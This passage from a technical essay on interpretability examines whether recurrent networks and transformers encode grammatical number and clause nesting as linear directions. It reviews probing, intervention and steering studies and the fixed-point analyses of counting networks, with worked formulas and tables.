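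Such relabelling needs care, because a new label chosen after the fact could make almost any failed probe appear to succeed. The Othello relabelling is convincing because the new label is simple, applies to every turn and leaves only 1% of errors. A label found by trying many would need to be tested on new games or sentences, as would Elman's component 11.

### Number and depth in later networks

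By 2018 researchers were applying the method to LSTM language models, recurrent networks whose gates control what they keep in memory. According to Belinkov and Glass, Giulianelli and colleagues predicted number agreement from an LSTM's hidden states and gates at several points in a sentence. They also used the classifier's errors to correct the states, which improved the network's later predictions. Hupkes and colleagues used diagnostic classifiers to study hierarchical structure in networks trained on arithmetic expressions, where brackets nest much as relative clauses do.

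These experiments use suitable labels, but accuracy at each word is not enough to support the decoding claim. Suppose an analyst fits one classifier after the subject, another after *who* and a third after the embedded noun, and all three score 95%. Number is then linearly readable in each of these contexts, but the three sets of weights could point in unrelated directions, in which case the network has no single direction for number. To test whether the network encodes number the same way throughout the sentence, the analyst can fit a classifier at one word and test it at the others.

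Embedding depth has been harder to read with simple probes. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues compared classifiers on a range of linguistic tasks, and predicting the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree was among the tasks that gained the most from a deeper, non-linear classifier. The networks may have stored depth in a non-linear form, or the classifier may have worked it out from other information about the words. Hewitt and Manning kept their probe for syntactic trees linear to stop it from learning to parse, but it measures distances between pairs of words. A distance is not a weighted sum of one hidden state, so their result does not show that depth has a direction.

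For large language models, Lee and colleagues' 2026 catalogue of findings includes plurality but not embedding depth. The plurality result comes from last-layer tests on word pairs in Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. These tests provide evidence that a direction represents plurality across many nouns, but they don't show whether such a direction persists across several intervening words and clauses.

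A linear readout does not always recover a feature. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a linear function to predict the model's representation of one item from its representation of another. This worked for relations such as country and capital, whose members often occur together in the training data, but failed for rarer ones such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the model had learned both relations well, so good performance does not guarantee a linear readout. The result also depends on the layer. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model, and there is no reason to expect a probe trained on the last layer to work there.

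Guo and colleagues (2025) revived Bullinaria's control by comparing how well embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation before and after the attributes are shuffled among them. The embeddings lined up better with the unshuffled attributes, which rules out the kind of spurious success that Bullinaria found with 160 words. Beating shuffled labels is much easier than being right in every context, though, as the colour probe for Othello shows.

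### Readable information that the network does not use

A probe can recover information that a network doesn't use. Belinkov and Glass illustrate this with a study of machine translation by Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017), who trained a classifier to predict tense from the network's encoding of a sentence. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. The researchers concluded that the network loses part of the information while producing the translation.

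In an SRN, one can calculate which direction the later output depends on. Take the simple case in which the hidden layer feeds the output units directly, and let $v$ be the output weights for *chase* minus those for *chases*. Just before the main verb, at word $T$, a small change to the hidden state affects the choice of verb only through its component along $v$. For an earlier word $t$, working backwards through the network gives the direction

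$$g_t = U^\top D_{t+1}\, U^\top D_{t+2} \cdots U^\top D_T\, v,$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $h_i(1-h_i)$, the slopes of the hidden units at that word.

Correct predictions make number linearly readable along $v$ at word $T$, but they don't require this at earlier words. The direction $g_t$ can change with each word the network reads, and it can change differently in *boy who boys chase* and *boy who chases boys* because the slopes differ. A single probe might still recover number at every word from another, more stable trace of the subject. It would then pass the decoding test, even though pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction after *who* might have little effect on the verb.

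## Intervention tests: whether changing a direction changes the verb

The direct way to find out whether a network uses a direction is to move the hidden state along it and see what the network predicts. For Elman's number axis, the test would start after *boy who boys chase*, where the grammar requires a singular main verb. Save the hidden state there as $h^{\text{sg}}$, and the state after *boys who boys chase* as $h^{\text{pl}}$. Then give the singular state the plural state's position on component 2, and leave its position on the other 69 components alone:

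$$h' = h^{\text{sg}} + \big[u_2 \cdot (h^{\text{pl}} - h^{\text{sg}})\big]\,u_2.$$

The number in square brackets is the gap between the two paths in Elman's plot at the fourth word. If component 2 is the axis the network uses, activation should move from the six singular verbs to the six plural ones, and the rest of the prediction should not change.

In an SRN, replacing all of $h^{\text{sg}}$ with $h^{\text{pl}}$ must produce the plural prediction, so the resulting shift also gives the test an upper limit. If changing component 2 alone produced 90% of that shift, Elman's axis would carry nearly all the number information that the verb depends on. If it produced only 10%, other components would mostly control the verb, even though the plot showed number on that axis.

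A harder version of the test changes the state after *boy who girl*, when two verbs are still to come, the first agreeing with *girl* and the second with *boy*. Moving the state along component 2 towards "plural subject" should make only the second verb plural. If both verbs changed, component 2 would carry some mixture of the two nouns' grammatical number, which Elman's plots don't rule out.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of causal methods, says that interventions had not yet caught on in 1991 because researchers could often understand the small networks of the time by examining them directly. The survey dates the first hints of the current wave of interventions to 2017 and 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a diagnostic classifier to edit an LSTM's activations.

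### Deleting, erasing, adding and swapping

Researchers now use several kinds of intervention. The invented two-unit network from the first section illustrates how they differ. Its state is (0.40, 0.20) after *boy who* and (0.24, 0.32) after *boys who*. Its number axis is $u = (-0.8, 0.6)$, its mean state is $\bar h = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the displacement from singular to plural is $v = (-0.16, 0.12)$.

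| Operation on the state for *boy who* | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete unit 1 | $h_1 = 0$ | (0, 0.20) |
| Erase the number direction | $h - [u \cdot (h - \bar h)]\,u$ | (0.32, 0.26) |
| Add a vector | $h + v$ | (0.24, 0.32) |
| Swap a component with *boys who* | $h + [u \cdot (h^{\text{pl}} - h)]\,u$ | (0.24, 0.32) |

Erasing leaves the state halfway between singular and plural, so it favors neither verb form. Adding and swapping both produce the plural state, but only because the displacement in this network is the same in every context. In a trained network their results can differ, because adding moves the state the same distance in every sentence, while swapping moves it a distance that depends on the pair of sentences used.

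Deletion is the crudest of these operations. Here it moves the state to +0.22 on the number axis, whereas the plural states lie at +0.1, and it also moves the state from −0.3 to −0.54 on the other component. If the verb then changed, either movement could be the cause. Erasing can also mislead. An analyst who forgets to subtract the mean and computes $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ gets (0.24, 0.32), which is the plural state, so the operation turns singular into plural instead of erasing number.

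Deleting and erasing test whether the network needs a direction to choose the verb, while adding and swapping test whether the direction is enough to set it. On a test with as many singular subjects as plural ones, an intervention that removes the subject's number should leave the network choosing the right verb about half the time, and one that reverses the number should make it choose the wrong verb nearly always.

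### Two number units in an LSTM

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) revived work on agreement with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases overall, but in 17.6% when four nouns of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. The first principal component of its word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly.

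Three years later, in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that carry grammatical number in a larger LSTM. The network had 1,300 units in two layers and was trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They set each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time, and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb.

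Deleting either of two units had an unusually large effect. Without unit 776, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun, such as *the boys near the car greet the guy*. Without unit 988, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Each deletion greatly reduced accuracy for only one value of the subject's number, so the researchers called 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. Neither deletion mattered much when the verb directly followed its subject. The main findings also held in networks trained from other random starting weights. Elman used a single network, so his results lack this check.

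The two units represent number along a single direction. Each unit stores a strongly negative value when the subject has the number that unit encodes, so changing the subject from singular to plural raises one unit and lowers the other. This moves the state along a diagonal in the plane of the two units. Deleting one unit removes only half of that movement, which explains why the damage is limited to one number.

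The rest of the network also encoded number, but only for a few words. Lakretz and colleagues removed the two units from the data, fitted a linear model to the remaining activity at the subject, and applied it at later words. They used only sentences in which the second noun differed in number from the subject. Their accuracy score was 1 if the model ranked all plural cases above singular ones, 0.5 for chance, and 0 if the ranking was fully reversed. The score stayed fairly high until the word before the second noun, then dropped to zero. The direction still encoded the number of the latest noun, but that noun was no longer the subject. An analyst who tested this direction only on short sentences would have concluded that it encoded the subject's number.

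A mechanism with so few units should struggle to track two subjects whose verbs have not yet appeared. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found similarly sparse units for number and grammatical gender in a network trained on Italian, then tested this prediction on it. The network handled the outer of two nested long-distance dependencies but did worse than chance on the inner one. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner dependency, but stayed above chance.

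### Nested agreement in six kinds of network

*Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021) uses the modern task closest to Elman's. Its artificial language has noun-like and verb-like words that agree in number, and adjective-like words that have no number. A whole sentence can stand between a noun and its verb, so nested sentences have the form noun, noun, noun, verb, verb, verb, with the last noun agreeing with the first verb. One probability controls how often sentences are nested, and another controls how many adjectives separate the nouns and verbs. Researchers can therefore make a sentence longer without nesting it more deeply, whereas in Elman's grammar a sentence could grow long only by adding relative clauses.

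They trained six kinds of recurrent network to predict the next word. Three were standard designs: SRNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units, a simplified relative of the LSTM. The other three had a built-in bias towards nesting, from either units that update at different rates or an added stack-like memory. They trained each kind on nine versions of the language, with a million words per version. The tests covered one to ten nested dependencies and up to 32 adjectives between the words that carry number, with 1,000 sentences for every combination.

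All six kinds of network handled longer gaps between subject and verb than those in their training sentences. One LSTM trained on sentences with at most 16 adjectives in a row also handled 32. None generalised systematically to deeper nesting, not even the networks with stacks. The LSTMs and the three nesting-biased designs tended to get the innermost and outermost verbs right and the middle ones wrong. Elman had attributed the loss of detail after about three levels of embedding to the limited precision of his hidden states. These results suggest that more elaborate networks trained by next-word prediction have a similar limit.

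Lakretz and colleagues then examined the LSTM from the version with the deepest and longest sentences. They deleted its units one at a time and listed those whose deletion brought accuracy below 55%. Sentences with up to five nested dependencies give ten combinations of depth and verb position, excluding the innermost verb. When the relevant noun was singular, deleting unit 23 brought accuracy below 55% in eight of the ten. No single deletion did so for the innermost verb, whose grammatical number several units seem to store at once. When the noun was plural, no single deletion brought accuracy below 55% until there were five dependencies.

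If a unit encoded number symmetrically, deleting it should affect both singular and plural sentences. One possible explanation for the difference is that zero is closer to the unit's plural values than to its singular ones, so setting the unit to zero makes the network behave as if the noun were plural. Swapping the unit's value between a singular and a plural sentence would test this, but the researchers only deleted units.

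### Several numbers on one axis

The researchers also plotted unit 23's activity in sentences with three nested dependencies. Before each verb, the unit's activity differed depending on whether the noun that verb had to agree with was singular or plural, so the same unit tracked three different nouns in turn. The first two principal components of the whole hidden state also showed separate trajectories for singular and plural before each verb.

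Lakretz and colleagues describe the pattern as fractal-like, because the earlier numbers remain present at smaller scales. Just after the third noun, its number makes a large difference to the state, and the numbers of the first two nouns make smaller differences within that. This is a scale-based code, in which size keeps the stored items apart. Let $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ be +1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, and suppose that the unit holds

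$$x = n_1 + 2n_2 + 4n_3.$$

The values 1, 2 and 4 are invented, but they show when each of the three linear claims holds. The displacement claim holds for every noun at this point in the sentence. For example, making the first noun plural always adds 2 to $x$. The decoding claim holds only for the third noun, which is plural whenever $x$ is positive. The first noun alternates between singular and plural as $x$ rises through −7, −5, −3 and −1, so no single threshold on $x$ separates the two.

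Whether an intervention works depends on the starting value of $x$. If all three nouns are singular, $x$ is −7, and adding 2 gives −5, the correct value for a plural first noun. If only the first noun is already plural, $x$ starts at −5, and adding 2 gives −3, which represents a singular first noun and a plural second noun. The addition carries over into the second noun, just as adding 1 to 9 carries over into the tens place.

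On such an axis, the three numbers have the same direction and differ only in step length. This conflicts with the idea that each feature has its own direction. It does not refute the strong LRH for the network as a whole, because other units might separate what unit 23 combines. Fitting a linear probe for the first noun's number to the entire hidden state just after the third noun would test this.

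The displacement for each noun also has to change during the sentence, because the first noun's number makes a small difference after the third noun and a large one just before the outer verb. Elman's number plot could not have revealed such a code, because both of his longer sentences had the same plural noun in the relative clause. All this evidence comes from one LSTM, and an SRN might have solved the task differently.

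### Reversing number in BERT

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) report the clearest early result on grammatical number in transformers. They studied BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and keeps a separate vector of 768 numbers for each position in the sentence. They hid the main verb in sentences such as *The author that the teachers admire is happy* and recorded whether BERT gave *is* or *are* the higher probability.

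They first trained a linear probe for subject number and took its weight vector as direction $b_1$. They removed that direction from the data, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process until they had $k$ perpendicular directions. The intervention then changes the state's coordinate $\lambda_j$ on each of them:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the intervention erases the coordinates, and with $\alpha = 2$ it reflects them to the opposite side. The largest effect came with $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, applied to every position at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Erasure alone would have left it near 50%, so the model was treating singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular. In an earlier study of the same kind, changes were at most 35 percentage points.

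This is strong evidence that BERT uses a linear code to choose the verb. It is weaker evidence that the code is a single direction, because it took eight directions to get the reported figures. If changing the subject's number shifted the state by the same vector in every sentence, one direction should have been enough.

Information about the subject's number also moved between positions. When only the subject revealed its number, changing the subject's vector in the lower layers reversed the verb's number. In *The author that admires the teachers is happy*, the embedded verb *admires* also reveals the number, and changing the subject's vector had no effect. In the top layers, interventions using directions found at the subject had no effect, while those using directions found at the main verb reduced accuracy to 7.6%. An SRN has a single hidden state instead of a separate vector for each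 position, so changing that state after the relative clause would affect all the information it retains about the subject.

### Principal components compared with other directions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) provides the most direct test of Elman's way of choosing an axis. It compares methods for finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, testing each direction by swapping the hidden state's component along it between two sentences. The models are Pythia transformers with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the model continues pairs such as *The guard that the customers hated* and *The guards that the customers hated* with *is* or *are*. Apart from the vocabulary, this is Elman's contrast between *boy who boys chase* and *boys who boys chase*.

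The score is the average change in the log odds of the two verbs. If $p$ is the model's prediction before the swap and $p'$ its prediction afterwards, the score for one singular sentence is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{is})}{p(\textit{are})} \cdot \frac{p'(\textit{are})}{p'(\textit{is})}\right).$$

The table gives Arora and colleagues' results for this task in the model with a billion parameters. Zero means no effect. For each layer, they took the position in the sentence with the largest average effect, then averaged these effects over the layers.

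| What is swapped | Score | Score minus control |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| First principal component | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Difference between the singular and plural means | 3.72 | 5.10 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 4.75 | 6.55 |
| Direction trained to change the verb | 5.30 | 3.94 |
| The whole state at that position | 4.44 | 6.01 |

With natural logarithms, the first principal component's score of 0.38 multiplies the odds of the other verb by about 1.5, and the difference of means' score of 3.72 multiplies them by about 41. The first principal component therefore has little effect on the verb, even though a single direction can have a large one.

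That result is evidence against treating the axis of largest variance as the number axis. It is weaker evidence against Elman's component 2, which he chose because it separated singular from plural. Arora and colleagues tested only the first component in their main experiments. In trials on the three smallest models, averaging it with the next few did not help, but averaging can obscure the effect of one relevant component among several irrelevant ones. To repeat Elman's procedure, one would swap each component separately and see whether any of them changes the verb.

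PCA did much better on another task in the benchmark, which contrasts sentences that begin with *No* and *The*. The first word affects whether *ever* or *never* can follow. The first component scored 6.62 on this task, close to 6.84 for the difference of means, probably because every pair contains the same two contrasting words, so the contrast accounts for much of the variance. In the agreement task the subject nouns vary, and differences between *guard* and *farmer* can obscure the difference between singular and plural. Number was also only one of many sources of variation in Elman's training set, which makes its place on component 2 more impressive.

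The trained direction is fitted to the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because the training method, distributed alignment search, adjusts it until swapping along it produces the other verb as often as possible. As a control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two verbs with the arbitrary words *dog* and *give* and trained the direction again. The last column of the table subtracts the effect on this control, which can raise a score because some swaps moved the control words the wrong way. After this subtraction, the trained direction scores below both the probe and the difference of means. The training method also found effects in a model with random initial weights, which could not have learned any grammar.

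CausalGym omits sentences with one centre-embedded clause inside another, so it cannot show whether the effective directions still change the verb at the deeper nesting where the recurrent networks had trouble.

### Adding the same vector everywhere

In a swap, a second sentence determines the size of the change. In practice there is usually no second sentence, and engineers add one fixed vector to every state to change a model's behaviour, a method called steering. This tests the displacement claim more strictly, because the same vector has to work whatever state the model is in.

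Braun found two predictors of reliable steering: how closely paired activations agree in direction, and how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. Reliability still varied greatly between behaviours. The thesis cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues in which steering helped on average for many behaviours but had no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Strong steering can also degrade the text. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

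The thesis also compared vectors from seven styles of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well, so success with one vector does not identify the direction that the model uses. A vector at 60° to that direction still has half its length along it, and will have some of the same effect.

Braun's evidence concerns an assistant's attitudes and personality, in a model from 2023. These features are much vaguer than grammatical number, which English marks with a small change to one word, and that vagueness may partly explain the failures. The failures still show that a direction can work on average without shifting every state in the right way. An average over many sentences would not reveal, for instance, the carrying error in the three-noun code. A steering test for number should therefore report how often the verb fails to change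 in each type of sentence.

### Unnatural states and unused pathways

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention can put a network into a state that no sentence would produce. Hao and Linzen used $\alpha = 5$, which turns a coordinate $\lambda$ into $-4\lambda$, four times as far from zero and on the opposite side. In an SRN, every hidden value must lie between 0 and 1, and an added vector can push a unit outside that range. A network's behavior in such a state may reveal little about how it processes real sentences.

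An intervention can also change the verb through a pathway that the network never uses on real sentences. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units. The first is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but has no effect on the verb. The second makes a plural verb much more likely when it is active, but is 0 in every real sentence. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a plural sentence into a singular one moves the singular sentence's state from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second unit and changes the verb. The diagonal then appears to be a number direction, although the network normally chooses verbs using other units.

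CausalGym's figures suggest that something like this can happen in practice. In the agreement task, changing the trained direction scored 5.30, while replacing the whole state scored 4.44. In a task about whether *While the students dressed* has a comma after it, the scores were 21.13 and 4.12. With natural logarithms, 21.13 multiplies the odds by more than a billion and 4.12 by about 60. Replacing the whole state at a position supplies everything the model had computed there for the other sentence, so the trained direction's larger effect cannot come from copying that sentence more faithfully. The change along the trained direction may outweigh information that the model still holds at other positions, or it may use a route that real sentences do not.

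This objection applies less to directions computed from the states alone than to directions trained on the output, because training on the output rewards finding a dormant pathway. In the two-unit example, real sentences vary only along the first unit, so both PCA and the difference of means return that axis, and swapping along it correctly leaves the verb unchanged. In the agreement task, the difference of means scored 3.72, which does not exceed the score for the whole state.

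Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by applying their intervention to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas the same operation on eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8 on average. The number directions are therefore specific to number, and general damage from the large value of $\alpha$ is no longer a plausible explanation for the reversed verbs. This check cannot establish that the model produced those verbs through the process it normally uses.

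The objection also matters less if the goal is only to control a model, because it is enough to change the verb reliably, even through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. But it matters a great deal for the claim that number has a direction in the network's ordinary processing.

Elman's network would allow an unusually clean version of the test because component 2 comes from the hidden states alone, and swapping its value keeps the state within the range of real sentences on that axis. If the swap changed the verb, it would be unlikely to have done so through a pathway the network does not normally use. No change would count against component 2 but not against every direction, because some of the other 69 components could also encode number. The next candidate would be the average difference between plural and singular states, tested on nouns and constructions not used to compute it.

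## How networks track counts, nested clauses and stored sequences

Swapping or erasing a component shows whether a network uses it at one word, but not how the network carries information from one word to a later one, as Elman's network had to do with the subject's number. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) called Elman's 1991 analysis "suggestive at best" because it left open how the network's solution compares with a stack, the last-in, first-out memory that a conventional parser uses for nested clauses. They therefore studied networks small enough to analyze in detail.

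### Fixed points and eigenvalues

In an SRN, each word $w$ applies its own function $f_w$ to the hidden state. If the same word repeats, the state may reach a fixed point $h^* = f_w(h^*)$, which the word no longer changes. A fixed point can attract nearby states or repel them. Elman's 1995 account of grammar relied on such points, but finding them requires calculation because a plot of a few sentences will not show them.

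Close to a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network well. If the state is a small displacement $\delta_t$ away from $h^*$, then one word later

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t, \qquad J = D\,U,$$

where $U$ holds the recurrent weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes $h^*_i(1-h^*_i)$. Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each repetition of the word multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$, so after $n$ repetitions it is $\lambda^n$ times its original size. The displacement shrinks if $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1 and grows if it lies outside that range. A negative $\lambda$ also throws the state to the other side of the fixed point at every word. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, the displacement stays as it is.

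Wiles and Elman illustrate the idea with a single hidden unit that feeds back to itself with weight 10 and bias −5. It has three fixed points, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. The slope at the middle one is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so it repels nearby values, while the slope at the outer two is about 0.07, so they attract strongly. Starting at 0.6, the unit moves to 0.73, 0.91 and 0.98, and then stays near 0.993. A network could store the number of a single subject this way, with singular near one attractor and plural near the other, and the dynamics would return the unit to its attractor when intervening words disturbed it. But the value it settles at doesn't depend on how far above 0.5 it started, so one such unit cannot hold a count or a series of nested subjects.

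### Two readings of Elman's shifted clauses

In Elman's plots, each further relative clause repeated the figure of the clause before it in a new position. On an additive reading, every level of embedding shifts the state by the same vector $v$. On a contracting reading, every level shrinks the state's distance from some point $p$ by the same factor $\rho$:

$$h_{d+1} = h_d + v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_{d+1} = p + \rho\,(h_d - p).$$

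The table applies both rules to a single coordinate, with $v = -3$, $p = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Each cell lists the main clause and two levels of embedding.

| Rule | Starting from 8 | Starting from 4 | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −3 | 8, 5, 2 | 4, 1, −2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Halve | 8, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |

From 8, the rules agree at the start and at the second embedding and differ only at the middle level. They also end in different places when they start from 4.

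The last column matters for subject number. Suppose that 8 belongs to a sentence with a plural main subject and 4 to the same sentence with a singular one. The additive rule keeps the gap at 4, so number satisfies the displacement claim at every depth. The contracting rule preserves the gap's direction but halves its size with each clause, so the network would still hold the number of the outermost subject, but as a smaller and smaller difference.

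The additive rule cannot hold everywhere in an SRN. The network reads *who chases boy* by applying three functions in a row, which together map the cube of possible hidden states continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map has at least one fixed point, where reading the clause does not change the hidden state. A constant step could still be a good approximation over the first few levels, which are the only ones Elman plotted.

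Elman gave no lengths for the displacements, and his plots show too few levels to decide between the contracting and additive readings. The degradation he reported after about three levels fits a contracting code, since repeated halving soon makes levels hard to tell apart. But an additive code would also fail once units came close to their limits of 0 and 1. His later description of the paths as spirals suggests a third possibility, in which each level rotates the displacement as well as shrinking it. In the linear approximation, a pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude below 1 produces this behavior.

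Three measurements on the same trained network would have gone a long way towards settling the matter.

1. Run sentences with three or more relative clauses, save all 70 hidden values after the same word of each clause, and compare successive steps. The ratio $\lVert h_3 - h_2\rVert / \lVert h_2 - h_1\rVert$ is 1 for an additive code and stays below 1 for a contracting one. The angle between the steps shows whether the path bends.
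2. Put the same clauses after two different beginnings, such as *boy* and *boys*, and follow the distance between the two states. This is the last column of the table.
3. Find the fixed point of the combined function for *who chases boy*, and calculate the eigenvalues there. An eigenvalue near 1 would let a difference last through many clauses, and one well below 1 would not.

Centre-embedded sentences provide another test, because the network must return to the outer clause each time an inner one ends. An additive code has to subtract $v$ at that point, whereas a contracting code has to expand the state again. If the code is contracting, the state update at verbs that close clauses should therefore have eigenvalues larger than 1.

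### Networks that learned to count

Wiles and Elman did this kind of analysis on the simplest language that requires a counter. Each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, as in *aaabbb*. The strings have the same pattern as centre embedding, in which several nouns are followed by the same number of verbs, except that the *a*'s are all identical.

They trained 20 networks, each with only two hidden units, to predict the next symbol. The training set had 356 strings with $n$, the number of *a*'s, from 1 to 11. Short strings were much more common, with 129 at $n = 1$ and seven at $n = 11$. Nobody can predict when the first *b* will come, but every symbol after it is certain, up to and including the *a* that begins the next string.

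Few networks found a good solution, and those that did lost it with further training. After a million symbols, nine had learned the language up to $n = 7$, and one generalised to 11. Most of the others predicted that the current symbol would repeat. After two million, four generalised to 12, and one of them reached 18. After three million, none succeeded beyond 11. Further groups of 20 gave similar results, each with at least one network that reached about 18. According to the paper's discussion, the best network's limit was 21, and adjusting the weights slightly by hand extended it to 85.

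Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one to rise steadily with each *a*, like a counter. While the *a*'s arrived, one unit swung back and forth in ever smaller steps and kept the other switched off. The first *b* reversed their roles, and the second unit swung in ever larger steps until it crossed the boundary at which the network predicts an *a*. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

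Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, explained the oscillation by linearising the network around its fixed points. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, a review of this line of work, give the numbers for a network with two hidden units. The *a*'s draw the state towards an attracting point at (0.44, 0.03), where the larger eigenvalue is −0.775. The first *b* sends it close to a repelling point at (0.05, 0.41), where the larger eigenvalue is −1.36. After $n$ *a*'s and $n$ *b*'s, the two effects almost cancel:

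$$(-0.775)^n \times (-1.36)^n \approx 1.05^n.$$

The state therefore ends at nearly the same distance from the repelling point for every $n$, at least for short strings, so a fixed boundary can detect the end of the string.

Some networks learned a solution with positive eigenvalues, in which the state stays on one side of each fixed point, but Wiles and colleagues report that these typically generalised less well. This may be because oscillation leaves a larger margin for error. The state must cross the boundary at the last *b* and not before. Without oscillation, the state one *b* earlier is closer to the fixed point by a factor of only 1.36, so a small error makes the network stop too soon. With oscillation, that earlier state is on the opposite side of the fixed point, away from the boundary. The nearest earlier state on the same side is two *b*'s back, and closer by a factor of 1.85.

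Only one of the three linear claims holds for this counter. Successive *a*'s put the state at positions along the eigenvector proportional to 1, −0.775, 0.60, −0.47 and 0.36, measured from the attracting fixed point. All the counts lie along one direction, but each further *a* shifts the state by a different amount (−1.78, then +1.38, then −1.07). No weighted sum of the hidden values gives the count either, because the positions alternate in sign. Wiles and Elman concluded that nobody can read the exact count off the state while the *a*'s are arriving. The linear analysis supports a milder conclusion, that someone who knew the fixed point and the eigenvalue could recover the count from the logarithm of the state's distance from that point, as long as the distance remained measurable. After 18 *a*'s, the distance is about 1% of its starting value.

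The linear analysis also explains why training was unstable. To count to high numbers, a network needs one eigenvalue just inside −1 and the other just outside it, but a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling exactly at −1. Near this value, small weight changes have large effects, and ordinary training tends to overshoot. Wiles and colleagues describe a more stable method that tries random weight changes and keeps those that improve the predictions. This method produced a network that handled strings up to $n = 49$.

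Networks can also keep two counts at once. A network with two state units processed strings such as *aabbcc*, which have equal numbers of three symbols. As it read the *b*'s, it counted down along one direction to check them against the *a*'s, and up along another to prepare for the *c*'s. The eigenvalues formed two nearly reciprocal pairs, −0.725 with −1.42 and −0.762 with −1.34. Each count had its own direction, much as the LRH would predict, but the step size varied in both counts.

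### Holding one count during another

Subject–verb agreement across a relative clause requires more than counting, because the network has to keep one piece of information while it processes another. Rodriguez and Wiles studied a language with the same requirement in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*. Its strings have the form *aaabbBBAAA*, where the number of *A*'s must match the number of *a*'s despite the *b*'s and *B*'s between them.

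They first worked out a solution by hand. A single value $z$ starts at 0. Each *a* replaces it with $z/2 + 1/2$, and each *A* replaces it with $2z - 1$. Three *a*'s followed by three *A*'s give 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. (The paper prints the second rule with 0.5 instead of 1, which would not produce these values.) Other units count the *b*'s in the same way, while a dedicated unit holds a copy of the first count.

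Then they trained networks with five hidden units on the 68 shortest strings. About half of the networks learned to predict the changes from one symbol to the next, but none learned the whole training set. The best network made one error on each of 28 strings. It still handled some strings well beyond its training, including one with nine of each symbol, which is 12 symbols longer than any training string. For that string, the network had to keep its count of nine *a*'s across nine *b*'s, though it had never seen more than three *b*'s follow nine *a*'s.

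During the inner sequence, the network kept the first count, the number of *a*'s, as a small influence on the path of the other counter, rather than as a steady value in any one unit. As a result, the states after the last *B* were clustered by the number of *a*'s. The following *A*'s then brought these states back almost to where they would have been without the inner sequence. After five *a*'s and two *A*'s, the states with and without an inner sequence differed by only 0.070 to 0.079 in total across the five units.

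This is an example of a learned code that changes form while the network stores it. A linear probe fitted just before the inner sequence might fail just after it, even though the information is still there and returns to its old position two symbols later. Elman's number plot suggests a steadier code, but only on one axis and for one kind of relative clause.

### Stacks in a bounded space

A counter records how many clauses are open. To choose the right verb for each clause, a network also needs something like a stack to store the noun that still lacks a verb at each level.

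In 1991 Jordan Pollack described a small hand-built device that checks whether brackets balance, and Tabor (2000) presents a version of it in *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks*. One unit starts at 1. An opening bracket halves its value and a closing bracket doubles it, so the string *(())* produces ½, ¼, ½ and 1. The brackets balance if the value ends at 1 without ever having gone above 1. An additive unit, which added 1 for each opening bracket and subtracted 1 for each closing bracket, would work equally well, but its activation would have no upper limit. The contracting design keeps every depth within a bounded range, so it is better suited to a network whose units cannot exceed 1.

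Tabor extended the idea to stacks of symbols. He used a language built from the sequence *abcd*, in which another complete *abcd* can interrupt the sequence after any of its first three letters. A device that reads such a string must remember which letter each interruption followed. Tabor stores this as a point in a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains a smaller triangle for each of the stack symbols A, B and C. Each smaller triangle is divided in the same way, and repeating the division produces a fractal called the Sierpinski triangle.

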